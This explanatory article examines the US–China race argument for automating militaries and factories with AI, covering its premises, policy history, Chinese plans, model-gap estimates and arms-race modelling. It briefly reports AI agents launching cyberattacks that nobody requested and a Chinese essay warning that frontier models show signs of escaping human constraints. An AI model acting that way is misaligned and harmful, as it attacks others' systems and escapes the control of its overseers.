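# The US–China arms-race argument for automating armies and factories with AI

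## The argument and its premises

The race argument is that, because a rival country is automating quickly, one's own country must automate at least as quickly. Here the rivals are the United States and China, and the automation relies on artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work that used to require human judgement. The simplest American version is that China is putting AI into its army and factories as fast as it can, so the United States has no choice but to do the same. The same argument can be made equally well in China about the United States. Officials, executives and columnists usually make it in a sentence or two, but it bears on military budgets, factory jobs, and whether a machine may kill someone without a person's approval.

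President Donald Trump gave a very short version of the argument on 13 September 2026. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. When reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether it should, he replied that the United States leads China and said, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

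The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives a fuller version of the argument, including what the US stands to win. It argues that the country "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to remain the leading military power. It asks the US Department of Defense to list workflows that AI could take over, and to make each switch permanent as soon as practicable once the automation works. It also calls for federal money for new manufacturing technology, and for talks with industry about the supply chains behind American robots and drones.

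Businesspeople make the argument about factories. Heather Carroll, an executive at Path Robotics, said in October 2026 that the United States needs automation to expand its manufacturing and to keep pace with China, which is adopting robots faster (Compton and Curto, 2026, *Robots could boost US manufacturing as America races to keep pace*). Path Robotics sells automation, so Carroll has a commercial interest in the argument, though that doesn't make her wrong.

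### Four premises and a conclusion

Speakers rarely spell out the steps. There are four premises, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. The rival is automating its forces and industry quickly and will continue whatever we do.
2. Faster automation brings military and industrial power that the slower side cannot offset.
3. Falling behind would cost more than deploying AI systems (putting them to real use) too early.
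4. Neither side can count on the other to hold back.

Conclusion: automate now, in the barracks and on the factory floor.

Premise 1 combines two claims, that China is automating quickly today and that it would continue to do so if the United States eased off. Robot counts, budgets and procurement notices can show how fast China is automating, but they cannot establish the second claim, on which the argument depends. In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz examined a related but more ambitious race argument, in which the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals. Mateusz observed that advocates of that race commonly hold that China would race anyway, and so see little point in trying diplomacy first. But if China's pace depends even partly on America's, an American acceleration helps to create the threat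 that its supporters cite, a situation political scientists call a security dilemma.

The important word in premise 2 is "offset", because an army with worse software may still have more shells, better allies or nuclear weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, and why people treat models as decisive while overlooking manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. Defenders of the race argument can fairly reply that their argument doesn't require domination. It would be enough if the slower side lost one war it could otherwise have won, or lost the industries it would need to fight one.

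Premise 3 compares the dangers of delay with those of haste, and its supporters usually defend it by claiming that a country that loses its lead can never regain it. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the weapons maker Anduril, who wants as much care as humanly possible "but we cannot slow down". During the Cold War, the reasoning goes, a country that fell behind in missiles could catch up by building more, whereas better AI helps to build better AI, so the leader keeps pulling further ahead. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made the same comparison official policy, declaring that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of moving imperfectly.

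If Brose is right about permanence, hasty deployment would be justified even if it did a great deal of damage. But the mechanism behind that permanence applies to software that does AI research, and welding robots and drones don't design their successors. A defender can correctly answer that the software inside both comes from the same fast-improving models. Even so, that software reaches the welding line or the drone unit through purchasing offices, testing and training, none of which speeds up merely because the models improve faster.

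Critics accept premise 4 more readily than the others. Bauschard, who thinks the case for racing has been asserted more than demonstrated, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that Amodei, who had just proposed a slowdown, said in a television interview that the hardest dilemma would be if China and other adversaries declined to join it. Trump sounded more trusting than either. Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) reports that, in the same exchange in Ireland, he said Beijing had lately been "very fair with us" and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, "wants to get along". But premise 4 requires only that neither government can check what the other is doing, even if each thinks the other means well. Whether it holds therefore depends on verification,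 the means by which one party to an agreement confirms that the other is keeping it.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is very broad. "Automate now" covers payroll software, air defence, car plants and the command of nuclear weapons, and the trade-off in premise 3 is very unlikely to be the same for each. Someone could accept the argument for missile interceptors, where a human may be too slow to help, and reject it for anything that might start a war by mistake.

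### Three contests that share a name

When Trump spoke of winning "AI", he could have meant any of three contests. Companies compete to build the most capable AI model, the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Armed forces compete to deploy AI in drones, targeting, planning and supply. Manufacturers compete to automate production. These contests involve different organisations, funding and timescales, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

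The United States has the best AI models. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that around the middle of 2026 open Chinese models trailed them by three to six months on some estimates and by about seven months on a broader one. The same article reports that the United States ranked only 24th in the world for AI use in an annual Stanford University index, at 28 per cent compared with Singapore's 61 per cent. These usage figures are civilian, but they show that a country can lead in developing AI without leading in using it.

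Ukraine's armed forces are an awkward example for the argument, because the country has no leading AI laboratory. Carlos Perez, of the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that Ukraine had demonstrated how to work AI into autonomous drone operations and adapt it during a battle, which the United States was still learning to do. War forced the Ukrainians to learn this, and they would have had to learn it even with a better model.

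China is well ahead in factory automation by at least one measure. It accounted for 54 per cent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics data cited in The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. Jonas Nahm, in an opinion piece reprinted as DT Next's *AI factories*, says Washington talks about AI as something found in laboratories and data centres, while China treats it as factory work. Kyle Chan of Brookings, a Washington research institute, thinks the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only computing power and the most advanced models mattered, but Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, adoption and machines in the physical world. Adoption includes more than robots, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* finds that surveys of AI use in the two countries contradict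 one another, depending on who asked and what counted as use.

Treating the contests over models and production as one makes the race argument look stronger than it is. Brose's point about unrecoverable leads concerns models, while Carroll's point about robots concerns production. Combined, they suggest that China is ahead in production and can never be caught, but neither speaker has given grounds for that conclusion.

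James Lewis, writing for CEPA, another Washington institute, would stop using the term "arms race" for AI. An arms race is a build-up in which each of two rivals arms faster because the other does. In the classic cases, battleships before 1914 and nuclear missiles after 1945, anyone could tell who was ahead by counting the weapons. Lewis argues that AI is a software tool that dozens of companies build for profit, and that adopting it promises economic benefits but not necessarily military strength. His argument is persuasive about AI models but less so about armed forces, which buy drones and targeting systems in countable numbers and take account of what the other side has bought. Whether the United States and China are in an arms race in this narrower sense depends on whether each is arming faster because the other is.

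The contests are plausibly connected, since a country with much better models might design weapons faster, write better control software for its robots and find more flaws in its enemy's networks. But Aaron Estes, a former US intelligence official now at the security firm Binary Defense, argues that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster and has the operational data to feed them. On this view, the gap of a few months between American and Chinese models matters less than the years an army needs to adopt either.

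### What the terms mean

Development is the building and testing of an AI system. Deployment is putting it to real use. Adoption is its spread through an army, an industry or an economy until it changes how work is done. A navy that tests an AI planning tool in a laboratory is developing it. If one ship sails with the tool, the navy has deployed it. The navy has adopted the tool when the fleet plans differently because of it and officers would struggle to go back. According to Estes, the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and operational use that people trust. In its Action Plan, the White House similarly blamed slow adoption across the economy, particularly in large, established organisations, more than any shortage of models or tools.

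Automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do, including any decisions the task involves. The Action Plan applies the term to both the Pentagon's back offices and its fighting forces, so it can cover an invoice system or a strike drone.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that someone launches towards a stretch of front, and that then picks out a tank and dives on it, is an autonomous weapon, but a drone that a pilot steers into a tank is not, even if it has an advanced camera. Most military automation does not involve autonomous weapons.

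Human control is a person's actual power to approve, refuse or stop a machine's action. An officer with two seconds to approve each of several hundred targets can press a button, and may be legally responsible, but has little control. An army can therefore keep a human at every desk and still lose human control by speeding up the work. This makes an argument for haste also an argument about whether people or machines decide, even if those making it don't intend that.

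### Who has made the argument

American alarm dates from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the American response. Within the year, a defence contractor and a think tank were comparing the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. The argument was also used early on to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces.

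The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel created by Congress, gave the argument its first full official statement in 2021. Its leaders were Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* described China as an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and called for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also described a contest of values, pointing to China's use of AI for surveillance and repression. This adds to premise 3, because the harm from falling behind then includes what the winner would do with its power. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of the same NSCAI report, makes the economic half of the case, that the country with the most resilient and productive economy will be best placed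 to lead the world.

Mateusz credits two 2024 essays with making the race thesis prominent; before them, talk of an AI race could mean ordinary economic competition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the AI company OpenAI had just fired, published *Situational Awareness* that June and presented AI as the most important national security challenge since the atomic bomb, as The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?* recalls. He argued that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly, deny rivals the best chips, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for support. Soon afterwards the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale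 of the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions, which left a gap in premise 1, on which its expensive proposal relied.

The Action Plan of July 2025 made the argument government policy. Its opening says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it must win "just like we won the space race". NSCAI's *Final Report* (2021) had rejected that comparison four years earlier. The difference matters because the space race had an end point, after which the winner could stop competing. The plan also shifted the emphasis from building AGI first towards getting American AI into use everywhere, including in the armed forces and factories. But the White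 House acknowledged in the plan that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, that this makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and that the government should pay for research on the problem.

By September 2026 Amodei, one of the argument's best-known proponents, had changed his mind about part of it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for pacing, the deliberate slowing of growth in AI capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Amodei still thinks that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and still wants to keep advanced chips from China. He changed his weighing in premise 3 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported his call, while Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia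 dismissed the risks as overblown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Transformer's larger charge is that technology companies promoted the race because it was profitable. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the military contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America must win "the AI War". Aschenbrenner went on to found a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Such interests are a good reason to check the argument's premises, but they don't show that the premises are false. People who favour slowing down are also accused of self-interest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, dismissed Amodei's proposed slowdown as an attempt to lock in an early lead through rules that would hold back newer firms.

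### The argument as heard in China

In his essay, Amodei asked American companies to slow down, and the reaction in Beijing was hostile. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", and a senior security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry, responding to separate American complaints that Chinese firms were copying US models, said that Washington wanted a monopoly. The chip controls help explain these reactions, because a slowdown that leaves China short of advanced chips would, from Beijing's perspective, preserve the US lead.

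This is largely the American argument with the roles reversed. Chinese officials openly state premises 1 and 4, that the Americans are pressing their advantage and that their offers of restraint deserve no trust. Premise 2 is also present if, as a commentator reports in Fox News' *We could win the AI war*, Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology". Premise 3 is much harder to find. In public the foreign ministry deplores "vicious competition" and asks for cooperation, and none of the September statements calls for faster automation of the Chinese army. But China trails in AI models and so has an obvious reason to present itself as held back by others, which makes its public language weak evidence of what it is doing.

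Each government's statements reach people in the other country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released the Action Plan. One Chinese participant pointed to its first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

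## Whether China is racing, and toward what

Premise 1 first claims that China is now automating its forces and industry quickly. China's leaders publish a lot about what they want from AI, because provinces, ministries and state companies take their orders from published plans. Those plans are better evidence of what Beijing wants than of what it has achieved, and their passages on the army are short.

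### The 2017 plan and AI Plus

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, which alarmed Washington in 2017, called for China to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That sounds like a race, and Americans have quoted the 2030 goal ever since. But the plan predates ChatGPT by five years, so it is poor evidence of how Beijing regards today's AI models.

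Since August 2025 the main instruction has been "AI Plus", in which the State Council (2025) told every province and ministry to work AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) is meant to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 AI is meant to run through the whole economy and society.

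These targets are less demanding than they look. The State Council counts AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and household appliances as smart devices, and it did not define penetration. China could get a long way towards 90 per cent as people replace their phones, without changing how its factories work.

The instructions for industry would be harder to satisfy. Companies are to use AI in design, pilot testing, production and service, and to build industrial systems that can perceive, decide and act. Farms are to get smart machinery, drones and robots. Under a companion plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials are to get three to five general-purpose models used extensively in manufacturing and ensure that every industrial sector has its own specialised models. The State Council also told officials to steer AI agents towards jobs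 that are dangerous or hard to fill, and to assess the risks to employment, so it was evidently worried about jobs as well as growth.

The State Council did not mention AGI or name a rival country in AI Plus. But it ordered work on better model designs, Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters, so it evidently cares how good Chinese models are.

### Half a sentence on general AI

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, the main statement of national policy up to 2030, in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. General AI appears only in part of one sentence. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to encourage innovation in agents, robotics and related technologies "while actively exploring pathways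 towards general AI". The translator seems to have added "actively", since the Chinese sentence, shown beside an English version in the online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, has only the verb "explore".

Observers disagree about how much the plan's mention of AGI matters. The consultancy Trivium China, in *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, gives the mention less weight. The Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which describes a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. Costigan adds that the government left the idea out of its 2026 work report, which sets the year's tasks. She concludes that Beijing sees general AI as worth pursuing over the long term but will not stake the country's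 future on it.

*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* offers a less reassuring explanation for Beijing's calm, which is that officials who gave AGI half a sentence in some 140 pages probably don't understand what it would mean. If that is right, the calm may end once they understand it.

The passages on computing power fit Costigan's reading better. The government committed to feasibility studies on very large clusters, which companies need to train the most capable models. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium told DigiChina that the plan's computing policy is largely about reducing waste. Chinese state companies and agencies have tended to run their own small data centres, and a state-backed institute puts the country's cloud utilisation at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. American export controls have made good chips scarce, so Beijing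 wants to pool the ones it has.

Parts of the same plan can be read as evidence of a race. Chorzempa points to its military metaphors, including a call to "storm heavily fortified positions", and finds it strikingly similar to the White House's Action Plan in aiming to accelerate both the development and the spread of AI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" to support leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute considers AI the organising logic of the whole industrial programme, which he thinks is much more security-driven than its predecessor.

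A commentary in Caixin Global (2026) found Beijing's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had built seven of the world's 28 highest-ranked language models. Beijing can also sound as if it is racing, partly because of a line about fierce international competition, but in the EUCLERA translation that line belongs to a passage on China's economy and its place in the world. In the chapters on AI, the drafters' competitive language is about industrial applications, where they want to "seize" strategic advantage. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly concludes that Beijing is giving priority to broad practical use and not concentrating exclusively on the frontier.

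### What the army is to become

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave it vehicles, ships and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through sensors and networks. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI takes over some of the work of interpreting sensor data, choosing a response and steering unmanned weapons. An intelligentised army hopes to win by understanding and deciding faster than its enemy.

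In the Five-Year Plan, the leadership ordered all three to advance together. According to Janes, the defence publisher, the military chapters prioritise the move towards intelligentised warfare and emphasise AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networked information. The plan gives few specific orders. In EUCLERA's wording, the armed forces are to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". "Counter-capabilities" presumably means ways to defeat enemy drones. The forces are also to make more use of their data and build an "intelligent military system". Officials must improve how the forces adopt advanced civilian technology, so a model that a private company trained for office work could end up helping military staff to plan.

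The government will "explore" general AI, but it will "fully implement" AI Plus and "fast-track" unmanned forces. The difference in verbs matters because Chinese planning documents are formulaic, and the officials who have to act on them pay attention to the wording.

The defence chapters contain nothing about human control of these weapons. They restate that the Party must have absolute leadership over the armed forces, with ultimate responsibility held by the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping. This insistence on control gives the Party its own reason to distrust unpredictable weapons. It could equally make machines attractive to leaders who doubt their officers, and the chapters also require stricter discipline to correct misconduct in the ranks.

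### The American intelligence assessment

Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, presented the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment to a House committee on 19 March 2026 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The agencies judge that China is the most capable competitor in AI and "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030". They also judge that Beijing is modernising its forces in every domain and wants to be able to take Taiwan by force if necessary, though it would probably prefer to achieve its aims without a conflict.

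This is the best official support for premise 1, and it comes from agencies with sources that no outside scholar can see. The agencies already held this view a year earlier, when, according to Dawn, they wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Their earlier report also made a more concrete military judgement, that the PLA probably planned to use language models to produce fake news, imitate people and support attacks on networks.

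Gabbard did not say, however, whether leadership meant having the best models, using AI most widely or supplying the models that everyone else builds on. The 2025 phrase "most influential" fits the worldwide spread of cheap Chinese models at least as well as a secret rush to build AGI. The date is the one that the State Council announced in 2017, so the judgement may rest in part on a public document. The agencies were describing an aim, and neither statement, as Gabbard and Dawn report it, is a forecast that China will succeed.

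### The "dangerous fiction"

Several China specialists doubt that Beijing is in the race that Americans describe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, like Kyle Chan, thinks Beijing mainly wants AI adopted widely for economic ends. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He considers it dangerous partly because, as in a security dilemma, believing the story could make it come true. Transformer's history of how technology companies promoted the race draws on a forthcoming paper he co-wrote.

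Critics of the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, have the stronger argument. A government with that priority would be unlikely to give it only half a sentence in its published plans, or to offer only feasibility studies for the computers it would need. Defenders of the race argument can correctly reply that no government would publish such a project, but in that case the published plans aren't evidence that the project exists.

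The critique does much less damage to the argument about armies and factories, because that argument is about adoption. The view that Beijing cares more about production lines than about AGI does more to confirm this version of premise 1 than to weaken it, though specialists often present it as reassuring. It would not reassure an American manufacturer who worries about Chinese automation, or a naval officer who has read the order to fast-track unmanned forces.

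China's plans don't show how fast it is actually adopting AI. Zilan Qian of the institute GovAI, who wrote *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that Americans keep mistaking China's stated ambitions for achievements. Ben Murphy of CSET, writing for DigiChina, finds the Five-Year Plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". State universities and institutes produce a larger share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in America, and Chinese companies often fail to put those breakthroughs to use. Murphy reads the plan's repeated promises to give companies a bigger role as a sign that this problem is getting worse. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German institute MERICS warns that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

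Some of China's push to automate with AI is working. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told DigiChina that driverless taxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities. She said American authorities had allowed commercial service in only six cities, even though American companies began experimenting years earlier. She attributes the difference to Chinese officials' ability to change the law, approve a pilot and set up a test zone together once they decide that an industry is strategic.

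Warnings about losing control of AI have also become stronger in Chinese official writing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

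The essay is some evidence that Beijing is interested in very powerful AI. Its implications for policy are less clear. A party that believes such systems could escape control has good reason to go slowly, but also to fear that the Americans will build them first. An essay on global governance also helps China present itself in diplomacy as the responsible power. This essay alone isn't enough to show which of these motives is strongest.

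### What Chinese companies want

Chinese AI companies are more openly ambitious than their government. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to create AGI. In June 2026, after a global ranking placed Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model second in the world, the founder of the Beijing company (known abroad as Z.ai) told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model before the end of the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*).

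Yet the leading Chinese companies have mostly published their models as "open weights", files that anyone, including an American competitor, can download and run. This would be an odd choice if they were pursuing a decisive strategic advantage. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, told DigiChina that it makes commercial sense for a company short of computing power to give its model away and compete on efficiency, which also happens to suit the state's support for open software. But Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed, and Alibaba has since done so with its large Qwen 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

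Qian argues that China's much-cited advantages, such as talent and electricity, also help these companies less than outsiders suppose. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is of little use to an AI company without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip is rated at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 is rated at 50 quadrillion for running models.

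### How many months behind

Rankings are a volatile measure of the gap between the two countries. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the same model had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released better ones. Samm Sacks told the newspaper that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

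Percentage gaps between American and Chinese models also mislead, because they compare test scores. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best models from each country at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. When a test has become easy, every good model scores close to the maximum, so even a large difference in ability shows up as only a few points.

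Estimates in months avoid that problem by measuring how long ago the leading models were as good as the trailing ones are now. The US government's centre for testing AI has made one (CAISI, 2026), and so has the research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry made a separate estimate for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the same skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

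| Estimate | What it compares | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | Nine tests in five fields, two of them held back from developers | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models | Index of many tests | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and best closed models | Same index | 4 months on average |
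| AISI, mid-2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models | Hacking tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking tests only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |

CAISI uses a method from school examinations that gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty by more. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the date when American models reached DeepSeek's level.

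How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails American models depends heavily on the choice of tests. It looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a familiar set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. The gap was wider on an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Overall, CAISI's figures imply that GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

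The lower figures in the table mostly compare open models with closed ones, so they don't directly measure the gap between the two countries. People quote them as the Chinese gap because the best open models are Chinese. Within AISI's range, the gap was larger on the longer task. On 70 separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the gap was around seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that AISI regards the break-in as weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. If the pattern holds, Chinese models are further behind on long, unsupervised work than on short tasks, and long, unsupervised work matters most for automation.

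Mozilla's estimate needs the most caution because Mozilla campaigns for open models and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Mozilla also calculated that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with the length of task they could handle doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

The gap widened in the autumn. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the summer's. But the US government had also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, and American companies had made it harder to train other models on their models'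 answers, a practice called distillation. Many observers think Chinese developers have relied on distillation, though several of the developers deny using it. Tom's Hardware projects that the gap will reach as much as nine months.

These estimates suggest that Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones during 2026, probably nearer to eight on difficult work, and were losing ground by the end of the year. There is very little time left for the prediction by Zhipu's founder to come true. The estimates cover only released models, and either country may have better unreleased ones.

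### Which contests China is in

China is clearly competing to automate production. Its government has set target dates, given orders to every province and committed state money, and its factories already install more robots than the rest of the world combined. Secrecy hardly affects this finding, because a government can't spread a technology through an economy that large without telling the people who have to use it.

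China is also competing to deploy AI in its armed forces, though the evidence for this is thinner. Beijing has publicly and emphatically ordered the building of unmanned, intelligent forces, and American agencies describe its military aims in similar terms. But a few paragraphs in a national plan cannot show how many such systems the PLA has, how well they work, or how much it lets them decide. Contracts and budgets can show somewhat more.

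Chinese companies are trying hard to catch up on AI models, with government help on chips and computing power. Neither the published plans nor the public American assessment shows that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, but it would be difficult to hide for long because it would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and many researchers from the small pool its companies employ. A change of policy would be easier to miss, since the next five-year plan is not due until 2031.

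## What the two states spend, and whether each reacts to the other

Military budgets should offer evidence of an arms race, because each side has to pay for whatever it builds, but rising budgets alone don't prove one. Two countries can both spend more every year without reacting much to each other. Between the world wars, Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who had turned to the study of conflict, developed a model that distinguishes an arms race from this largely independent growth.

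### Richardson's model

Call one side's stock of arms x and its rival's y. Each year x changes by

ky − ax + g

and y changes by the same formula with x and y swapped. The first term is the reaction, where k is the number of arms a side adds each year for every one its rival holds. The second is the drag of cost and weariness, which grows with a side's own stock. The constant g covers every motive unrelated to the rival, such as a war somewhere else, factory jobs, or admirals who like ships.

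Arms stop growing when the three terms add up to zero. If the two sides are identical, each then holds g/(a − k). The table uses a = 1 and g = 10, then shows the effect of doubling one side's g to 20 while the other's stays at 10.

| k | Each side settles at | If one side's g doubles, that side settles at | And its rival settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 33 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 153 | 147 |
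| 1 or more | never | never | never |

As k nears 1, even a modest increase makes a huge difference. At exactly 1, the reaction cancels the drag and each side adds 10 a year forever. Above 1, the growth accelerates, which is the runaway race people usually have in mind.

Rising budgets alone don't prove that an arms race is happening. If k is 0.5 and both sides' g doubles, each side's budget rises from 20 to 40. An observer might well call that a race, although neither side has become more sensitive to the other.

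The right-hand columns complicate this, because a country that arms in response to a war elsewhere still makes its rival arm if k is above zero. The rival responds to the weapons, whatever the reason for buying them. An American build-up prompted by the war in Ukraine could therefore lead China to arm, even if nobody in Washington was thinking about China.

Richardson thought his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think, and governments sometimes do stop to think. Estimating k, the strength of one state's reaction to the other's arms, takes many years of reliable figures from both countries, which don't exist for military AI. The available evidence is therefore circumstantial: how fast spending grows, what it buys, when decisions were made, and what reasons officials gave.

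### Is the spending large enough?

Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that military AI was not an arms race, mainly because so little money was involved. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires that two or more countries increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and that they do so because of competition with each other rather than domestic politics. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race was above 10 per cent and sometimes reached 20 or 25. To show how little was spent on military AI, Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

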